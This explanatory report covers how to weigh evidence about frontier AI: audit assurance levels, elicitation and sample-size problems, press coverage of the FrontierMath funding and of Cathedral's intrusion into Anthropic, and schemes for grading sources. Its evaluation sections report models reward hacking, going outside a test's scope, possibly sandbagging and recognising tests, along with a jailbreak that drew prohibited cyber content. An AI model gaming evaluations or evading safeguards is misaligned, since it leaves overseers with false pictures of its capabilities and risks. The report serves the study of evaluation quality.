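| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents about it | Most of what the company says | A three-week test found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2, moderate: months | Grey-box access to important systems, samples of logs, records of computing power, safety documents and staff interviews | That the sampled areas are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving it | The company's own tests can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
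| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware itself and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the system's designers | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

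An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but it will probably miss those that need skilled elicitation, and it can't detect deliberate concealment. An AAL-2 audit can expose a company's carelessness, such as publishing only its favourable results or not following its written policy. Even AAL-3 wouldn't satisfy someone who thought the company would take any chance to cheat. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000–600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the two highest levels cost several million dollars a year.

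According to the proposal, AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice as of January, and AAL-2 was expected to become feasible by mid-2026. Nobody appears to have graded the field on this scale since then, but the deepest recent assessments have some features of AAL-2. One example is METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, although it relied largely on data from Anthropic. At AAL-2, auditors should base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather directly.

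The best current work is therefore probably between AAL-1 and AAL-2, and AAL-3 remains a proposal. Most outside testing is AAL-1 at best, because evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, as Charnock and colleagues noted in their September paper on embedded assessments.

Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain business if companies adopted the paper's levels. The levels are still useful because they tie each conclusion to what the auditor assumed. A reader can apply them to any audit by asking whether its conclusion is stronger than those assumptions allow.

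### Why access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states its central argument in its title and discusses how to make outside evaluations useful now that leading companies have promised access. The distinction matters because companies can easily announce access, but an evaluator with a staff login can spend months inside a company and still run a test that doesn't bear on the claim they want to check.

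Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating evaluations like any other scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that measurement supports. Her example is a biology paper that claims a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it. The evidence may be sound, but the cells could also be breaking the protein down faster.

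AI evaluations can have the same gap. A model that answers difficult questions about viruses has relevant knowledge, but its answers don't establish that a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory. A human uplift study tests this more directly. It measures how access to AI changes people's performance, usually by randomly giving some participants access and comparing them with the rest (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

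There may be no good test for some risks. Cotra points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. An evaluator with more access would have more material to study but would still lack a good test.

### Elicitation errors in both directions

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) cites AISI's tests of simulated cyberattacks. When AISI raised the limit on the text a model could process and produce from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit. An evaluator limited to 10 million tokens would have underestimated the model, and even AISI's best result was a lower bound on its capability.

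Test conditions can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, in which it exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the intended work. When METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. Someone who relied on the first figure would have expected the model to complete much longer tasks, including harmful ones, than good evidence supported.

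An unrealistic budget can exaggerate a danger too. Suppose a model completes an attack in 2% of attempts, and each attempt costs $1,000. An attacker would need 50 attempts on average, which would cost $50,000. A government could easily afford that but most teenagers couldn't, so whether the test overstates the danger depends on which attacker the evaluator has in mind. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

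### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

OpenAI wants evaluators to match the test set-up to the claim they are testing. To find the limits of a model's ability, they should use the strongest set-up a capable user might realistically build, including the scaffold, which OpenAI calls the harness. To compare models, they should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount.

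A standard scaffold makes a comparison fair, but it may lack a feature that one model needs. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's own cyberattack simulations when the scaffold kept the relevant parts of a long interaction available. A comparison that ran every model on a scaffold without that feature would still have understated what GPT-5.5 could do.

Much of this advice could make OpenAI's models look more dangerous, which is a reason to take it seriously. The playbook uses a failure of OpenAI's own safeguards as an example, and those safeguards would have looked better in a weaker test. AISI's experts found a single attack method that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited cyber content for all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a custom scaffold that applied the method repeatedly.

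OpenAI also benefits from strong elicitation, which raises the scores that help sell a model. The company asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding tool. That is reasonable because customers use Codex, but a comparison that ran rival models in a plainer scaffold would favour OpenAI. The warning that an excessive budget can overstate a problem is correct, but a developer could use it to dismiss almost any unwelcome result. Evaluators can guard against this by setting and justifying the budget before they see the results.

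Tests for misalignment are meant to measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and the playbook explicitly leaves open how to run them. OpenAI says more research is needed on how scaffolds affect these tests.

### Sample size

Small samples make rare behaviour easy to miss. If a model misbehaves in 10% of cases, the chance that it behaves well in 30 independent runs is 0.9^30, or about 4%. A clean result from 30 runs is decent evidence that the rate is below 10%, but weak evidence about whether it is 5% or zero. An evaluator would need about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of one in a thousand with similar confidence. Even that rate could matter for an AI agent that carries out millions of tasks.

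Positive findings are uncertain too. Claude Mythos 5 went outside the scope of AISI's cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs (21%). If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate under those conditions would be about 11% to 35%. This result is enough to establish a serious problem, but not to show that a later model with a rate of 15% has improved.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, gives the example of a developer that plans ten trials, loses some to technical faults and reports five because everyone wants to launch. Outside evaluators face similar pressure when their access ends on a fixed date, and limits on how often they can query the model may keep their samples small. With grey-box access, an evaluator can see the probability of each word and can sometimes calculate how likely an answer is without asking the same question hundreds of times.

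### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research (2026) warns that evaluation awareness could let a deceptive model appear harmless in tests. It could also lower a capability score if the model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. A larger sample won't correct for evaluation awareness.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by suggesting to the model that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, but that its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none in the versions without the threat.

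The correct answers are reassuring, but the 52% makes them less so. A model that suspected its honesty was being tested might have answered honestly for that reason. Apollo could identify this problem only because OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning. An evaluator that saw only the answers would have reported the result without this caveat, and so with less justification.

### How companies responded to outside findings

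A warning from an evaluator may be out of date if the developer has since fixed the problem. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of such fixes. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings.

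The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and a hazard that developers' own safety frameworks treat as credible. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

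There was no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. The researchers found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings counted as getting no response. A developer might fix a flaw without announcing it, to avoid helping attackers or embarrassing itself, or include the fix in its next model without crediting anyone. Some companies may also have known about the problem already. The study suitably concludes only that there is little public evidence of companies responding consistently in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

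If a company doesn't disclose whether it has fixed a reported flaw, readers may overstate the current risk by citing the original warning or understate it by assuming a fix. The Belfer Center compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the repair. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators retest after each correction and check whether it has caused related faults.

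### Whether a finding applies to the released model

Even without a deliberate fix, the model people use may differ from the one an evaluator tested. Developers often keep changing a model until its release, so the early results of a longer evaluation may describe a version that no longer exists. AISI's 96% figure on evaluation awareness, for example, comes from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

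Testing only the final version of a model can miss problems that occur before it exists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. A developer may also use more dangerous models internally than the one it offers for testing. A favourable finding about the public model can then be true and still give a misleading picture of the company.

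After release, a developer can alter a product's behaviour without changing the underlying model. It might give the model a new tool, relax a filter or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this configuration drift and warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold and automatically withdraw the findings when those conditions change.

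How much a later change to the product matters depends on the finding. If an evaluator showed that a model can write working exploits with its filters off, a new filter doesn't affect that result. But a finding about how easily users can get exploits from the product could become obsolete with the new filter. Readers should therefore check whether the current product's version, tools or safeguards differ from those in the report in ways that affect the claim. If the developer has withdrawn the tested version, nobody outside the company can repeat the test on it.

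### What a gradable report must state

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, asks what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. OpenAI's more detailed list covers the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation and the checks for distorted results. It covers the test well but leaves out the developer's part in it, such as what the developer withheld. Readers may not be able to tell that something is missing. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR acknowledged removing some supporting context from its *Frontier Risk Report* without marking each omission.

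A reader needs the following facts to grade an evaluation:

- the exact claim, and whether it concerns the limits of a model's ability, a comparison between models, the strength of safeguards or a tendency to misbehave
- the model version, test dates, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards, with any known differences from the released product
- the depth of access, the time allowed, and what the evaluator took on the developer's word
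- what the tasks involved and how the evaluator scored them
- the elicitation methods, the number of attempts per task and the budget, including whether performance was still rising when the budget ran out
- the number of runs, including failed or excluded ones, and the uncertainty in the result
- how the evaluator checked for refusals, faulty tasks, leaked answers, reward hacking, sandbagging and evaluation awareness, and how any confirmed cases affected the score
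- what the evaluator or developer removed from the report, and whether the conclusion depends on it
- which changes to the model or product would make the finding out of date

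## What press reporting adds and where it fails

Even a complete evaluation report covers only what the evaluator set out to test, so it is unlikely to reveal that a company secretly paid for a benchmark or kept quiet about a break-in. The company may not disclose these facts either, but journalists sometimes uncover them. How much to trust a press report depends mostly on the reporter's evidence, which can vary a great deal between stories in the same newspaper.

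### What stands behind a press report

Press reports are usually strongest when they are based on documents the reporter has obtained, because a document shows what someone wrote, even if its contents are false. In October 2026 *The Washington Post* read a draft report by Cathedral, a security startup, about how its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. The *Post* could establish what Cathedral had written, but Cathedral was still the source for much of the account.

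A named witness has a reputation to lose, and readers can ask how that person knows. But many of the named people in AI stories are commentators who saw nothing themselves. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025), a *Fortune* newsletter, took its headline from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about human-level AI, who was giving his opinion of how OpenAI had presented its o3 model to the public.

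Unnamed witnesses may be the only people willing to talk about a company that could sack or sue them. Readers can't judge their motives, so the value of what they say depends on the reporter's judgement and on whether anyone can check the details. Meyer criticised an Axios story from January 2025 in which unnamed sources said that an unidentified company was preparing "Ph.D.-level super-agents". Because the story didn't name the company, it would have been hard to disprove. The same newsletter relayed a *Washington Post* story about an unnamed former employee of Covariant, a robotics company, who had complained to US authorities about its deal with Amazon. The complaint valued the deal at $380 million, over three times the level at which Amazon would have had to notify competition regulators. A regulator could check this story even though its source was anonymous.

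News agencies supply the same story to many newspapers, and broadcasters share theirs with local stations. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a story for the US public radio network NPR, covers doubts about the science and independence of AI evaluation. Jefferson Public Radio in Oregon carried the story on its own website, dated three days after NPR's version, so someone searching for coverage could easily count it twice.

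A rewritten company announcement is the weakest kind of news report, since the journalist may have added nothing but a headline. Evaluation Cards, the database of published benchmark results, has a guide that advises journalists to find out whether a score is the company's own and to name whoever ran the test. The guide also warns that a blank in the database means nobody reported a result, not that the model failed. Its advice to cite the database instead of a launch post is less convincing. If the score first appeared in the launch post, the database only repeats it, and a careful reporter would cite both.

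Guest opinion pieces appear under the same masthead as news but without the same reporting behind them. In November 2026 *Fortune* published *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), about a White House accord in which AI companies committed to bringing in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai argued that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do this work or what independence requires, and recommended minimum qualifications for assessors, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so these rules would probably bring the firm business. They could also exclude small research groups that test models well but have no accreditation.

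*Fortune* disclosed this interest above the article, and Desai's central claim is easy to check against the text of the accord. Much of the advice is sound, such as the warning about firms that assess controls they helped to design. But a citation of only "*Fortune*, November 2026" would make a seller's argument look like reporting. Meyer, who works for the magazine, put questions to OpenAI and reported that the company had not answered. Desai had no such obligation to seek out the other side. Citations of opinion pieces should therefore name the author and the author's employer.

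### What journalists find

Journalism is most valuable for facts that no benchmark can measure and that a developer would prefer to keep quiet, including flaws in products. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that the three companies had paid researchers who found flaws in their AI agents, but had issued no public advisories warning people still using the affected versions. The researchers knew about all the flaws and each company knew about its own, but customers had no easy way to find out.

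Journalists can also reveal that a developer has shortened or skipped a test. A system card describes the tests that took place, and an evaluator the developer didn't invite has no report to publish. One example of such reporting is the unconfirmed story that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1.

Companies sometimes disclose serious incidents before any journalist finds them. According to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found three incidents and published them before the trade press covered them, and OpenAI's disclosure did more than any reporter to bring them to light.

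Stories also come from disputes inside organisations, because someone who loses an argument at work may take it to the press. The best-documented case involving a benchmark began that way.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which it and OpenAI later reported different scores for o3. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, while earlier models had scored no more than 2%. The same day, Epoch posted the fifth version of its paper on the benchmark, in which it thanked OpenAI for the first time for its "support in creating the benchmark".

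Few people seem to have noticed that line until January, when a contractor for Epoch, writing under the name Meemi, published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. Meemi complained that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement, and also reported hearing second-hand that OpenAI could see the problems and answers. The evidence at this stage was thin, because the claim about access was hearsay and, as one commenter pointed out, "support" need not mean money.

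Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, confirmed both points in a reply under the post. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the source of the funding, and that OpenAI had access to much of the dataset but not all of it. The confirmation was strong because Besiroglu was in a position to know and the admission embarrassed Epoch, whose work depends on people trusting its tests.

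Journalists brought the funding to a much larger audience, though they didn't discover it. TechCrunch covered the story, and Slashdot reposted its report as *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* traced the disclosure to the one line in the revised paper. Meyer credited the forum post and asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training o3, but had received no reply by publication.

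The fullest confirmation is Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would receive only the problems in that set, not the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

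Epoch also explained that it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It had asked before the launch in November and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. But the agreement had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Meyer's statement that OpenAI had "apparently instructed Epoch AI not to tell anyone" was therefore too strong, and some of the blame for the silence belongs to Epoch.

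The 50 reserved problems caused further confusion. Besiroglu had written as if the set already existed and made independent checks possible, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing it. The Decoder reported both versions in one article without pointing out the conflict. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer criticised Epoch's messages about the set as muddled. The difference mattered because, until the set was ready, Epoch had no way to test o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI hadn't seen.

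None of this established that OpenAI had cheated. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement not to train models on the problems, and Glazer personally believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model itself. Epoch's later, lower score for o3 doesn't settle the question, since it came from a different version of the model. Several commenters on LessWrong worried that even if OpenAI never trained on the problems, it could run the benchmark as often as it liked and use the scores to decide which experimental models to develop further, while its rivals couldn't.

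The case did change the benchmark's standing as evidence. Until January a reader could reasonably have believed that no developer had seen the problems, but it then became clear that one developer owned them. Epoch promised to disclose sponsorship and data access in future, and Epoch AI's *Our Funding* now lists grants with dates and amounts, including $22.7 million from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

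### Cathedral and Anthropic

The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic is harder to resolve because each side controls part of the evidence. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral in 2026. Cathedral tested Anthropic's systems under a programme in which the company invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. On October 26, the *Post* reported on Cathedral's draft findings. Anthropic uses the affected systems to run its business, so the dispute concerns the company's security, not how its Claude models behave.

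| Point | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What was exposed | Meeting transcripts, pay and job offers, and Slack messages | A "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records |
| What stayed safe | No reported claim to have reached model weights | Users' conversations, source code and model weights |
| Time taken | Less than 12 hours | Less than 12 hours only after several days of failed attempts |
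| Conduct | Kept access to data to a minimum | Broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all its testing |
| Importance | A "wake-up call" for every American company | Cathedral overstated the risk to national security |

Anthropic's confirmation that outsiders got in is the most reliable part of the story, since the company would rather it hadn't happened. Its statement that nobody reached the model weights, which a thief could use to copy a model, calls for more caution, because customers and the government would want to hear it and only Anthropic has the full records. But Cathedral doesn't appear to have claimed that it reached the weights, though it would have gained a great deal from doing so, which makes Anthropic's denial more credible.

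Both accounts of the time taken may be true. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* reported that, according to Anthropic, "under 12 hours" covers only the successful phase. Someone who wanted to know how quickly AI agents can break into a company would need the total time, including failed attempts.

In the argument about conduct, Anthropic and Cathedral are partly addressing different questions. Anthropic complained that Cathedral hadn't reported everything it did, Cathedral answered that it had looked at as little data as possible, and both claims could be true. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which may not be the exact set of rules in dispute, Anthropic tells researchers to report any data they access by accident and asks them not to reveal a weakness publicly until it gives them written notice. It says it only wants to coordinate the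 timing. Outsiders can't tell whether Cathedral complied without seeing what it sent to Anthropic.

Both companies had a lot at stake. Cathedral sells AI-driven cybersecurity, and hacking a well-known company is excellent advertising for it. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that investors have valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion. It also reports that one of the founders, Gavin Kliger, was formerly the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly took part in the Pentagon's public falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic sells to businesses that need to trust it with their data.

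An unnamed Trump administration official told the *Post* that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. The official's interests are unclear, but Tangermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that at least three federal agencies have contracts with Cathedral. The remark is evidence that someone in government was worried, but it is very weak evidence of what Chinese hackers can do.

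According to other outlets, the *Post*'s reporters read the draft, obtained Anthropic's response and spoke to the official. This established that the intrusion took place and what each side said about it. No reporter appears to have seen the system records that could settle the remaining questions. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, rightly told readers that neither account had been independently confirmed and that Cathedral's report was still a draft.

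### Circular reporting

The Cathedral story appeared in American and French outlets within two days, but this was mostly *circular reporting*, in which several reports seem to confirm one another but all rest on the same original source. Such repetition adds little or nothing to the probability that a claim is true, however many outlets carry it.

Tracing a story to its first source takes a few steps:

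1. Take one claim at a time, because a single article can draw on several sources.
2. Follow the links and the words "according to" back to someone who saw the event, the document or the data.
3. Compare quotations, figures and errors across the reports. If they match closely, the reports probably share a source.
4. Note anything a later reporter added, such as a new interview or a correction.

Yildirim and Tangermann make this easy for the Cathedral story by crediting the *Post* and linking to it. Chowdhary doesn't mention the *Post* and cites Cathedral's draft report directly, so the article looks like a separate investigation. But it includes, almost word for word, the statement about Anthropic's monitoring that Tangermann says a spokesperson gave the *Post*. Chowdhary may have taken it from the *Post*, or Anthropic may have sent it to several outlets. Either way, the statement counts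 once, as Anthropic's own account.

The article in *Le Monde Informatique* links to the *Post* and to the business site Quartz, and both links contain a tag that ChatGPT adds to URLs it provides. This suggests that someone found the sources through ChatGPT, though it doesn't show that a chatbot wrote the article. The journalist still explained the 12 hours, and a later report can help readers understand a claim this way without adding new evidence for it.

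Claims can also get stronger as outlets repeat them. Yildirim wrote that Cathedral's agents had found "paths to" sensitive information, and *Le Monde Informatique* described the information as potentially accessible. Chowdhary wrote that the agents "reached" it. Finding a way to access information is different from accessing it, and a reader would need the draft report to know which Cathedral meant. The stronger wording isn't based on new evidence, so it deserves no extra weight.

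Automatic copying can do worse damage. A reworded copy of TechCrunch's FrontierMath story, also titled *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*, calls Besiroglu one of Epoch's "atomic number 27 - founder", evidently because the software took the "co" in "co-founder" for the chemical symbol for cobalt. The copy also changes words inside direct quotations. In its version, Besiroglu regrets that Epoch couldn't be "diaphanous" with its contributors, where the original has "transparent". Invitations to TechCrunch events, left in the text, reveal its source. A better rewriting program could alter quotations without leaving such obvious signs, so it is worth checking them against the original.

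### Whether press reports should change a rating

The best argument for using stories like these in ratings of models or companies is that leaving them out rewards secrecy. If only developers' documents and formal evaluations count, a company can protect its score by publishing little and keeping evaluators out. In early January 2025, a rating that relied only on those sources could have treated FrontierMath as a test no developer had seen, although OpenAI owned the problems. Waiting for the company to confirm a story doesn't solve this, because the company can then block a change to its rating by refusing to comment.

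The best argument against lowering a developer's rating because of press reports is that coverage follows public interest more closely than risk. Reporters write far more about Anthropic and OpenAI than about small developers, so a rating that fell with every bad story would partly measure fame. It would also penalise developers for disclosing problems. Anthropic got unfavourable headlines in July 2026 for incidents it had found and published itself, while a company that never checked its records would have had none. Rivals or people with a grievance could also lower a company's score by talking to a reporter anonymously.

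A sensible compromise is to let a press report change a rating once it leads to evidence the rater can cite directly, such as an authentic document, an admission or testimony from a named witness. Until then, the rater can attach a dated note to the rating and ask the company to respond by a deadline. If the company doesn't reply, the note should record that, so that silence has at least some consequence. A story based on unnamed witnesses could count sooner if several of them knew the same facts independently and the reporter explained how they knew.

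On this approach, Besiroglu's reply would have been enough for an assessor to stop treating FrontierMath as independent of OpenAI, but not to mark o3's score as false. Anthropic's admission could lower its company security rating slightly, even though Cathedral's larger claims remain unsettled. It shouldn't affect ratings of Claude's capabilities or behaviour, because the intrusion provided no evidence about either. Assessors would note the report that Anthropic had shut AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1 and ask both organisations about it.

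## Systems for grading sources and evidence

Two careful readers can disagree about how much weight to give a story like Cathedral's, and without a shared scale they can't easily see where they differ. Intelligence agencies, medical researchers and Wikipedia's editors have the same problem, and each group has written rules for grading sources or evidence.

### The Admiralty code

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO uses a version of it. The grader gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information.

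| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on how often the source has been right before, so a new source gets an F however plausible its story is. The number depends mainly on whether other, independent sources confirm the information. F and 6 mean only that the marker has too little information to judge, so they aren't the worst marks. An analyst, who often had no part in the marking, then uses the code to decide how much weight to give the report.

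The NATO standard, in the text Dragos posted online, requires graders to consider reliability and credibility "independently of each other". They should give a credibility rating of 5 (improbable) to information that contradicts earlier reports or conflicts markedly with the target's usual behavior. That rule would work badly for AI, where true reports often depart from past patterns. Even Epoch AI's lower FrontierMath score for o3 was far above any earlier model's and would have looked improbable.

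### Experiments on the two scales

Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study how intelligence analysts make judgements, criticised the code in 2019 for imprecise terms such as "usually reliable", which has no number attached. Most sources reportedly get a B2, which would make the mark of little use for telling them apart. Irwin and Mandel suggested that graders like B2 because it signals confidence in the source without sounding overconfident.

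Older studies suggest that markers don't rate reliability and credibility independently. Baker and colleagues found in 1968 that they mostly chose matching pairs, such as A1, B2 and C3. Miron and colleagues reported in 1978 that markers may use the source's reliability as a clue to the information's credibility, but not the reverse. Some matching is reasonable, since a source with a good record is more likely to be right this time. But if the number is mostly based on the letter, the analyst is counting the source's reputation twice.

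People also interpret the codes inconsistently. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) gave US army captains two tasks. In one, they read reports about two camps, each with its own code, and chose the camp more likely to come under attack. In the other, they gave each code a probability. A captain was consistent if he gave the higher probability to the code he had preferred in the first task. In a third of cases the answers conflicted or the probabilities were equal, and the vast majority of the captains were inconsistent at least some of the time.

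In 2023 Mandel, Irwin and two colleagues reported two small experiments in which a total of 57 participants estimated twice how likely information with a given code was to be accurate. Their two estimates were closer together when the letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 or E1. This was worrying because a separate rating for the claim is most useful when it differs from the source's rating.

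Larger experiments later cast doubt on that result. They involved 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Participants rated codes from 0 to 100 on several questions and answered some questions twice. In both groups, errors were smallest for codes whose letter and number matched only partly, such as A3. Among the analysts, errors were largest for codes that matched fully.

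The researchers also reanalysed the data from the 57 participants with their new measure of error. The average error was 0.30 for matching codes, 0.23 for conflicting ones and 0.20 for those in between. The old measure tended to give smaller errors for ratings near either end of the scale, where ratings of A1 and E5 usually fall. But the new measure isn't neutral either, because it mildly penalises extreme ratings. C3 did better than conflicting codes with similar average ratings in both comparisons the researchers made, though only one difference was statistically significant. It is therefore still unclear whether conflicting marks make people less consistent.

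Better evidence suggests that people use both marks. In the larger experiments, a better letter and a better number each raised the ratings, by similar amounts on most questions, though the wording of the question could change which mark mattered more. The analysts rated an improbable claim from an excellent source (A5) as more *trustworthy* than a well-supported claim from a bad source (E1), but they rated E1 as more likely to be *accurate*. On a form for grading AI claims, the question should therefore be whether the claim is true, because "trustworthy" seems to make people think about the source.

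These experiments mostly tested whether each person interpreted the codes consistently, which is easier than agreeing with others. Someone who interprets a B3 differently on two occasions can't reliably match a colleague's interpretation. Participants in the recent experiments saw only codes, without reports attached, so they may do better with real material. Icard has proposed replacing the code with a grid of nine described categories, which rates the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false. The descriptions could reduce the guesswork, but nobody appears to have compared the grid with the code in a large experiment.

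### ICD 206, the US sourcing standard

Intelligence Community Directive 206 (ICD 206) sets sourcing rules for finished reports by US intelligence agencies. Analysts cite every source behind their analysis and comment on the sources rather than grading them. According to Pangea Research's newsletter article *Show Your Work*, the 2015 version is meant to make analysis more credible and transparent and to help readers assess the quality and scope of its sources. Readers must also be able to find and retrieve the originals.

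The software company Babel Street describes a related US standard for citations. Besides the author, title, date and web address, each citation needs a source descriptor, a short description of "factors that affect or indicate the quality or credibility of a single source". For Anthropic's 3.1% figure on Mythos 5.2, an analyst might write that the developer ran the test itself, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, on a model that often suspects it is being tested. A reader learns far more from this than from a grade of B2, and can ignore any factor they think is unimportant.

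Prose descriptors are harder to use on a large scale. Someone comparing 50 companies can't sort or average 50 descriptors, and two analysts might stress different weaknesses in the same source. The retrieval rule also fails when the source is secret. An ordinary reader couldn't have used a citation to find the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment, though METR's table of what it could and couldn't discuss showed that there was a gap.

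### GRADE in medicine

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system that medical panels use when they write treatment guidelines. The panel assesses all the studies on one outcome of one treatment, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and rates the certainty of the estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. For the same drug, certainty can be high for strokes and low for a rare side effect.

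Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers don't decide who gets the treatment, usually starts at low. The panel can then lower the level for five reasons:

- *risk of bias*, such as patients knowing which treatment they got
- *inconsistency*, when studies disagree and nobody can explain why
- *indirectness*, when the patients, treatment or outcome differ from the ones the panel cares about
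- *imprecision*, when there are too few patients or events for a firm estimate
- *publication bias*, when studies with disappointing results have probably stayed unpublished

A serious problem lowers the certainty by one level and a very serious one by two. The panel can also raise the certainty, mostly for observational evidence, if the effect is large (such as a treatment that at least halves the risk), if more treatment produces more effect (a dose-response pattern), or if any remaining bias would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

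All five of GRADE's reasons for marking down evidence have counterparts in AI. For example, a quiz about viruses is only indirect evidence about laboratory work. GRADE's reliance on several studies of the same question is harder to transfer, because usually only one party has reported a result on an AI benchmark, so inconsistency can't appear.

Panels have to judge how serious a flaw is, so two panels can reach different levels from the same studies. But they must explain their judgements, which lets readers see where they disagree. GRADE also doesn't mark evidence down solely because of who paid for it, and this weakness matters more for AI. A panel could therefore miss the kind of sponsorship bias that the Cochrane review found, unless it fell under one of the five reasons for marking evidence down.

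### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's editors judge whether a source is good enough for the particular sentence it is meant to support. The rules favour published sources with a reputation for checking facts, and define an independent source as one with no stake in the subject. A company's own publications can support facts about the company if the claims aren't unduly self-serving or about other people, and the article doesn't rely mainly on those publications. Surprising or important claims need several high-quality sources.

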